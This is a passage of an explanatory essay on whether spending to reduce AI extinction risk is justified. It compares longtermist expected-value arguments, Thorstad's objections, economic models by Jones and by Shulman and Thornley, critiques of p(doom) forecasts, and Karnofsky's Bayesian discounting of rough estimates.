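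By April 2026 Matthews was working for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety groups, and thought it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) regretted dismissing a technology because it did not yet exist and so few mainstream institutions were worried about it. He did not say that anyone could now measure how $1,000 affects the risk of extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post accepted that the AI people had foreseen the technology's progress, but saw no strong evidence that they had made it safer.

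### Later risks also threaten the future

Neither Matthews nor Alexander questioned the number of future lives. Bostrom multiplied the reduction in risk by all 10¹⁶ of them, which assumes that humanity will survive the full billion years if it avoids one catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts Bostrom's moral premises for the sake of argument but objects that a later catastrophe may kill everyone long before then.

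His simplest model gives every century the same risk of extinction, *r*, and gives every century that people survive the same value, *v*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

People who get through the present century have that century and can expect the same future again from its end, which makes *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r* in all. If someone removes this century's risk entirely, the chance of getting through it rises from 1 − *r* to 1, a gain of *r*. The benefit is

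*r* × *v*/*r* = *v*,

or one century of value.

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, the gain from removing it for this century does not depend on its size. At 20% a century, people who survive this century can expect five centuries, counting this one, so removing this century's risk gains a fifth of five centuries, which is one. At 1%, they can expect a hundred centuries, and a hundredth of that is also one. A higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they save. Thorstad points out that this is awkward for anyone who believes both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

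In Bostrom's cautious case, a billion people live for a century each, which makes a billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century means about five billion lives in expectation, counting those of the present century. A risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ is then worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad also tried assumptions more favorable to Bostrom. If value grows so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one, and the hundredth ten thousand times as much, then removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% and about five million when it is 0.02%. Without that growth, a measure that removed 90% of the risk in every future century would be worth only 45 present centuries if the risk started at 20%, and it is hard to think of a law or institution that could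 do that.

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics…* (2023), Thorstad recalculates a published estimate of the value of reducing biological risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. On their most favourable figures, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. The best global health charities can provide a year of life for about $100.

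Low birth rates may also make the future population smaller, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom based his estimate on how many people the Earth could support, but demographers base theirs on how many children people will have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which global fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, too few to replace the parents, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future lives at stake, Bostrom's risk reduction saves an expected 300. A projection over many centuries deserves little confidence, and birth rates could recover. But Bostrom's constant population is also a guess about the distant future, and it is less consistent with what demographers observe.

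Space settlement makes room for more people, but its value also depends on later risks. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health now with spending it to improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He supposed that survivors would spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on survival did more good as long as the later risk of extinction stayed below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks that settlers would pause for about a thousand years at each star before their descendants moved on. With that change, the later risk has to stay below roughly 0.15% a century for spending on survival to do more good.

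### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad's result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls. Many people who worry about extinction think instead that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". On this view, technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, but if they survive the next century, or the next few, they will be much safer.

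In that case, most of the benefit of reducing risk now comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. The chance of surviving the next century is 80%, and the safe future that follows is worth about 1,000 centuries, so the benefit is roughly 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for other assumptions, in centuries of value, with the same 20% risk during the dangerous period.

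| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger must therefore end soon, and the later risk must be very low and stay low, since even a small risk adds up over millions of years. If the risk is constant, it can be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have just a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years.

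Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such safety. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would reduce the risk by enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner used economics to argue that as people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but notes that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while people who fear AI and engineered diseases blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while those who worry about extinction say they spend far too little.

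Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI researchers are most likely to make, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on a forum for effective altruists, describes the arrival of superhuman AI as a transition that people go through once. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, but much of the danger from superhuman AI may be over if people survive its arrival. A friendly system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might then protect people from all other dangers. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%.

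Even that modest chance restores much of Bostrom's result. If people who survive this century have a 5% chance of lasting the full billion years, his risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves about five million lives in his cautious case. To bring the number down to 50, one would have to put the chance of lasting safety at only about one in two million. Thorstad has given good reasons to doubt particular stories about how the danger will end, but they don't justify being that sure it won't, and Alexander's advice about adding zeroes applies to sceptics about the future too.

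But nobody has shown that the chance is as high as 5%. When a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement." The AI version also requires a protecting system that would keep to its makers' intentions for millions of years, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and handle threats nobody has thought of yet. People who think alignment is very hard have more reason than most to doubt that this will happen.

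### Strong longtermism

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who helped to develop longtermism, have made the most systematic case for giving priority to the distant future. In a 2023 summary of their argument, they separate two claims. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that the far future matters most in determining how good our actions are, and deontic strong longtermism is the claim that it matters most in determining what we ought to do. They defend both claims even if "the far future" means everything after the next hundred years.

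In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill start from the premises that the future is vast in expectation and that consequences matter equally whenever they occur. If so, the best thing anyone can do is probably whatever most improves the far future, unless nobody can predictably affect it. They therefore look for ways to affect it, such as reducing the risk of extinction, steering the world towards a better condition that is likely to last, or paying for research into what would help. In an example from outside AI, they estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each.

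Greaves and MacAskill consider the reliance on tiny probabilities one of the most pressing objections to their view. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* illustrates it with a choice between spending $1 billion on AI alignment, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and helping many people now with near certainty. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people from malaria. If the catastrophe is extinction and only the eight billion people now alive count, the alignment work saves 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the malaria spending. If the 10¹⁴ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth also count, the alignment work saves about a billion in expectation.

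If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, with ten billion lives in each, the alignment work saves about 500,000 people. That is 2.5 times as many as malaria nets would save, rather than 5,000 times as many, and a modest error in the 1-in-100,000 figure could reverse the result. So strong longtermism can still hold under Thorstad's arithmetic in a case like this one, without relying on minute probabilities, but the margin is no longer so large that the exact numbers seem unimportant.

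Longtermists can restore the margin by counting larger future populations, but they then have to rely on smaller probabilities. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the billion dollars does more good than malaria nets even if its chance of success is only a little over two in a billion. With the 10³⁶ lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for a settled Milky Way, a chance of one in 10³⁰ is enough. Greaves and MacAskill first reply that people who refuse to act on such small chances have to accept implausible consequences elsewhere. A government that spends the whole billion does not need this reply, since 1 in 100,000 is not an outlandish chance for a public safety programme. A donor who contributes $1,000 has a millionth of the effect, or one chance in 100 billion, and is much more likely to need it.

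## The argument that the risk is large enough to matter to people alive now

Most AI risk researchers would rather not defend a donation with a one in 100 billion chance of helping. They argue that the probability of catastrophe is in the percent range, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by vast stakes, and that the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to act.

### A probability in the percent range

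*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports an informal poll in which people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth acting on for the sake of septillions of future people.

The post's own guess of 1% is lower partly because people who find the evidence alarming take jobs in AI safety, while others work elsewhere. Someone whose colleagues say 99% may also come to see 50% as moderate. But the post argues that it is significant that the technology's developers give such answers at all, since nobody who works on batteries or malaria vaccines would.

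The reply fails if the probability is tiny. A commenter under *AI might kill everyone*, a post that puts the risk at a few percent, guessed that humanity has about a one in ten million chance of going extinct in the next ten years. He started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade. That is a sensible starting point for natural dangers, but no other mammal has tried to build machines more capable than itself, so the record of other species is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

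### One person's share of the effect

Thornley illustrates his objection to relying on a high p(doom) with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to fix the toss in return for a passer-by's wallet. When the passer-by doubts him, the stranger replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. This doesn't help the passer-by, who needs to know the chance that handing over the wallet will change the result.

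A commenter objected that people usually cite a high p(doom) when they discuss what society should do, not one person. Thornley accepted the distinction. He thinks that if the risk is high, we can safely assume that the world or the American government could avert it, but that this assumption is far too doubtful for an individual.

Rob Wiblin, whose comparison with election volunteers Carey had used, tried to supply the missing number for individuals. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, describes someone who believes there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable people who spend their careers on it raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Together they have a

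0.10 × 0.003 = 0.0003

chance of making the difference, which is 0.03%, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. If everyone alive would otherwise die, that share is worth about 480,000 lives in expectation.

Wiblin allowed that these numbers might be far too optimistic, and asked critics to argue about them instead of calling the work a mugging. As a rough check, he noted that five more people would have increased the total effort at the time by 20%, which implies a field of about 25. The field is now much larger. If five people joined 2,500 others and their effect shrank in proportion, each would have about one chance in 1.7 million. That is still equivalent to saving an expected 4,800 lives. Saving that many people from malaria would cost $24 million, at $5,000 each.

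The weakest number in the calculation is the one-hundredth that Wiblin credits to the team. The programmer Bram Cohen doubts that such teams achieve nearly that much. A reader of his blog summed up his view as that dedicated AI safety work has only a tiny chance of helping, however large the danger. Cohen wants people to work on safety while building actual AI, and compares safety-only groups to people who search for alien life by interviewing "alien abduction" victims.

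### Votes, seat belts and fire services

Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, had already compared work on existential risk to voting. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* cites estimates that one vote decides an election among *n* voters with a probability of about *k*/*n*, where *k* is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the contest is. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth *b* dollars to each of *n* people. The expected benefit of one vote is then

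(*k*/*n*) × *n* × *b* = *kb*.

The size of the electorate cancels out. If *k* is 10 and the better government is worth $100 a person, a vote is worth $1,000 to the country whether a million people vote or a hundred million.

The comparison with voting shows that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth taking, but it makes the case for AI research look stronger than it is. A research career takes far more time than the hour it takes to vote. Election rules also guarantee that each vote counts once and for the candidate the voter chose, whereas nobody can guarantee that a research project makes AI safer.

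Seat belts are a similar case. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* informally puts the chance of a serious crash on a short drive at one in a hundred million, and wearing a belt is still sensible. But a belt takes two seconds to fasten, and there is ample evidence that it works.

A town's fire service is closer to the case of AI because many people share the cost. Most buildings never burn, and one household's taxes hardly affect whether an engine arrives in time, but the town funds the service because everyone's taxes together do reduce the risk. Another commenter on Thornley's post argued similarly that the worry about tiny probabilities in AI disappears if many tiny contributions add up to a large change. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each. It would be foolish for all of them to do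 nothing because each one's effect was only one in a million. But the argument assumes that they can achieve the percentage point together, and each person's average share would be zero if the group achieved nothing.

### Gowers and the mathematicians

The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered the same question for his own profession. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. That month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society urged the society to declare AI development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*.

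Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he accepted although he was no expert and was less alarmed than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it. He writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it is surely worth doing, because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

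The figure is right if Gowers means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If he instead means that mathematicians would remove a thousandth of a 5% risk, they would save about 410,000 lives. Either result would easily justify an institute, but Gowers offers the reduction as a supposition, not an estimate. He also reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

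Gowers had until recently worried more about climate change. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. In it, he argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now thinks most of his objections were first thoughts with well-known answers. He is still too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk, and hopes only that readers who dismiss it will first learn those answers.

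### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments often have to decide how much to pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Economists' standard method uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay to reduce small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how agencies estimate this value. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous jobs.

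Suppose that each of 10,000 workers accepts an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000. The added risk will kill one of them on average, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

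At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. American output per head is about $85,000 a year, so the average person should value the removal of that risk at more than a year's output. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. No future generations enter into it. If the risk is only one in ten million, as the commenter on *AI might kill everyone* believes, removing it is worth one dollar.

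Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure by another route. In their model, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the very low probability they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If all the risk came at the moment AI took over, the planner would develop such AI only if that risk was below 0.28%. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the planner chooses between a risky future and a certainly safe one, so the 10% is the value of complete safety, if someone could supply it. The figure doesn't measure how much safety a government would get by spending another billion dollars.

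### Jones's model of AI spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does include the effect of the money in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether that was the right amount, and uses the episode mainly to show that economists can analyse the risk from AI as they analysed the pandemic.

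In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The person cares only about their own life. If *x* is the amount spent, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, that happens when

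*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, which corresponds to $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

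The full model gives much larger answers. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
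|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2% and shares of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is 0.1%, or when money is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

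The baseline result, however, fails the simple test that Jones begins with. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which would understate the cost of safety by a factor of ten. With everything in years and the other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is zero at a 1% risk and stays zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. At a 10% risk, it is 15.8% of output.

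So under the corrected model, heavy spending is still justified for someone who puts the risk at 10%, as many AI safety workers do, but not for someone who puts it at 1%, unless spending reduces risk more than Jones assumes. It may well do so, because in his baseline the first few billion dollars are hardly more effective than the rest, whereas a government would probably start with the cheapest and most useful measures. Even a year of American output, about $28 trillion, removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk in that baseline. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs about $850 a person, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, less than a hundredth of a 1% risk. The case for spending that much depends on whether any programme could do this, and there is little evidence on what AI safety work achieves.

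### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar reduces the risk by much more. They combine the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, counting only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they derive a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If it would kill five of every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years.

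They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, among them prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if there were a thousand worlds that fitted our present evidence, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The rest of the calculation is deliberately cautious:

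1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if we ignore the benefits to future generations and all foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. At that reduction, with the standard $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

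The size of the assumed risk reduction is a judgement, and the cautious version leaves only a modest margin for error. If the programme lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, it leaves Americans now alive worse off. Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to reduce the risk more than twenty times as much as a dollar does when a year's GDP is spent in Jones's baseline.

The programme also has little to do with AI. Pandemic defences account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that they list, and AI for at most $10 billion. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for making another Covid less likely, so a reader who thinks the risk from AI is zero could support nearly the whole plan. The AI work therefore needs its own justification. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is well spent if it has at least a one in 65,000 chance of preventing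 a global catastrophe within the decade.

The chapter also explains why so few people act on the risk by themselves. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but someone who works for it bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Governments can solve this problem by taxing everyone to fund the work. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for such spending, but warn them against asking for much more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They expect spending based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve nearly as much, because it would already fund the most effective measures and each further measure would reduce the risk by less.

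But a calculation that counts only living people can also favour taking the risk. AI might cure diseases, and anyone who would otherwise die of one has a reason to want it soon. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes an earlier paper by Jones, which finds that if AI brings only explosive growth, the gain outweighs the risk of extinction only if people continue to value extra wealth highly as they get richer. If AI also greatly lengthens their lives, much larger risks can be worth accepting. So safety measures that delay AI not only cost money but also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and neither Jones's spending model nor Shulman and Thornley's estimate includes those deaths.

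### From small risks to the death of everyone

All these calculations use prices estimated from small personal risks. Shulman and Thornley apply them to a risk reduction not much larger than those in the original research. Their programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years, while studies often use changes of 0.01 points in a single year. Removing a 1% risk is a hundred times that usual change, and applying the same price to a 10% risk gives $1 million a person, which most people do not have. People in great danger might give up nearly everything, but they cannot pay more than they have, so the price per unit of risk has to fall as the risk grows. Jones's model partly accounts for this because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have less left to spend.

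The people in the studies also expect their families and countries to outlive them. Extinction would destroy those too, so people might pay more to avoid it than to avoid only their own deaths. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, as some agencies have recommended for deaths from cancer, which are usually more unpleasant than accidental ones. But no job offers extra pay for accepting a small risk of human extinction, so nobody can observe how much higher the value should be.

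Preventing many small accidents also differs from preventing one enormous one. A road-safety law expected to save 181,500 lives will save roughly that many. If Shulman and Thornley's assumption is right, their programme will save nobody from a global catastrophe in 999 cases out of 1,000, and about 183 million Americans in the remaining case. Cost-benefit analysis gives the two the same value. Some governments would pay more to avoid the single disaster, and others would prefer the law because they could use accident figures to check within a few years whether it had worked. They couldn't check the programme in the same way, because a decade without a catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome with or without it.

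## The argument that the estimates are too unreliable to act on

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, could recommend a budget only after assuming a probability of catastrophe and guessing how much spending would lower it. Some critics say that nobody knows the true figures, and that a government shouldn't act on a number someone made up. These critics don't claim that the true figures are small.

### No record and no theory

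Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay in October 2026, after Coxon's warning had put p(doom) in the news. They ask how a forecaster could persuade someone who doubts an estimate. The forecaster might point to similar cases in the past, deduce the estimate from a theory they both accept, or simply ask for trust.

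An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only a fifth. For AI, the proposed reference classes include extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these involved a machine more capable than its makers.

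Astronomers can estimate the risk of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, then extend the curve to impacts too rare for anyone to have witnessed. They can also use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier than those used for asteroids, and the comparison gives no evidence about whether people would lose control of such a system.

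That leaves personal judgement, and even forecasters who spent months trying to persuade one another gave estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields they expect the fatal event to come from.

Forecasters with good records might earn some trust even without explaining their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that a forecaster can have a good record despite large errors about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. Evaluators would need to score about a hundred million predictions under the logarithmic rule, a standard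 way of scoring forecasts, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so either could score better by luck. If they answered the same questions, about 1,400 on events with a true chance below 1% would be enough. But nobody could assemble even that many settled questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe. It would take far more to tell a forecaster who is right about one-in-a-million risks from one who exaggerates them.

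Narayanan and Kapoor make a political objection, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. But a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would impose a definite loss on everyone who stood to benefit from them, and a guess about the future is a poor reason to give those people. Whoever wants the restriction therefore bears the burden of proof.

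This standard is harder to apply than it looks. Governments spend heavily to deter nuclear war, although no two nuclear powers have ever fought one and its probability is also a matter of judgement. People can also reasonably reject dangers that others impose on them, just as they can reject restrictions. If a company builds something that some of its own staff think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the public bears that risk based on the company's private opinion. Whether the builder or the regulator should have to prove its case first is a political question that better forecasts would not settle.

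### What a forecast is for

Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), draws a stronger conclusion from the scatter of estimates. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes in a passage that The Irish Times quotes, which suggests to her that they contain little information about the world. Yet she also thinks that superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, are probably closer to the truth than a group whose estimate was much higher. That judgment requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Wide disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one estimate, but some estimates can still be better than others.

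Véliz also believes panic over these forecasts makes the world more dangerous, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. She says the future "gets produced" rather than predicted.

P(doom) estimates are hard to interpret because forecasters may be assuming different human responses. One who says 2% may expect strict regulation, while one who says 20% may expect none. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of a collision course. The lower figure depends on somebody preparing a deflection, so it isn't a reason to skip the preparation. Scientists can avoid this confusion with asteroids by leaving human action out of the estimate, but they can't do that with AI, because people build AI and companies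 try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take in the 1980s and 1990s. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, they would not have known whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister can't work out from a p(doom) of 10% whether to guard against stolen models, engineered viruses or a company that loses control of its own agents. But the minister also has to divide money between AI and other dangers, and a vivid description of each danger doesn't help with that.

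Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which people can check and which may tell us something about larger ones. The blogger titotal is less hopeful, and argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, as one can for terrorist attacks. Any such trend would probably imply a minute chance of extinction, and it would describe today's systems rather than the later ones that people fear.

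### Giving rough estimates less weight

A donor can still use an unreliable estimate by combining it with what they already know and giving it less weight the rougher it is. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains how. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they work, wrote it in response to donors who chose whichever charity had the highest estimated value, however unreliable the estimate. Some of them said that charities working against extinction must be the best, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

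Karnofsky starts by comparing two restaurants, a new one with three reviews that average 5 stars and an older one with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. He describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews to each product's real ones, all at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

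For charities, the imaginary reviews become a prior, which is the range of results that a donor expects before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, then

adjusted value = (prior mean/σ₀² + estimate/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²).

Suppose that a typical donation does 1 unit of good, and that the donor's prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A charity claims to do 1,000 units, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is

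(1 + 1,000/1,000²) ÷ (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001.

Another charity claims only 10 units, with an error of 1. Its adjusted value is (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the modest claim with good evidence is worth more than five times as much as the extravagant one.

This correction is much harsher than the ones people usually make. Someone who hears a claim of a million units might think it 99.99% likely to be worthless and still value it at 100 units. In Karnofsky's example, where the prior has a mean of 0 and the error is as large as the claim, a claim of *X* is worth *X*/(*X*² + 1), or about a millionth of a unit when *X* is a million. Larger claims therefore count for less, so Pascal's mugger can't make his offer more persuasive by raising it.

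Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. He commented under the post that most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and relatively far off, and that people would learn little from a detailed model of the danger until they knew enough to act. GiveWell soon encountered the problem in practice. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that it found major errors in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid.

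Karnofsky's adjustment applies most directly to estimates of what a donation achieves, such as Wiblin's guess that five researchers could achieve 1% of the possible improvement in AI safety. A donor whose experience suggests that most projects achieve little should reduce that figure greatly. The size of the reduction depends on the donor's prior, which is a weakness of the formula.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

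Under a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the true value is 1,000 or more is less than one in 10²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. Someone who adopts that prior has almost ruled out, before looking at any evidence, that a donation could be a thousand times as good as the average.

A heavy-tailed prior assigns a higher probability to exceptional cases. Suppose that every donation does at least 1 unit of good, and that the chance it does more than *x* units is 1/*x*². The average donation then does 2 units of good, and one in a million does more than 1,000. The table compares the two priors.

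| Claimed value | Typical error in the claim | Adjusted value, bell-curve prior | Adjusted value, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 | about 970 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | about 9.7 |

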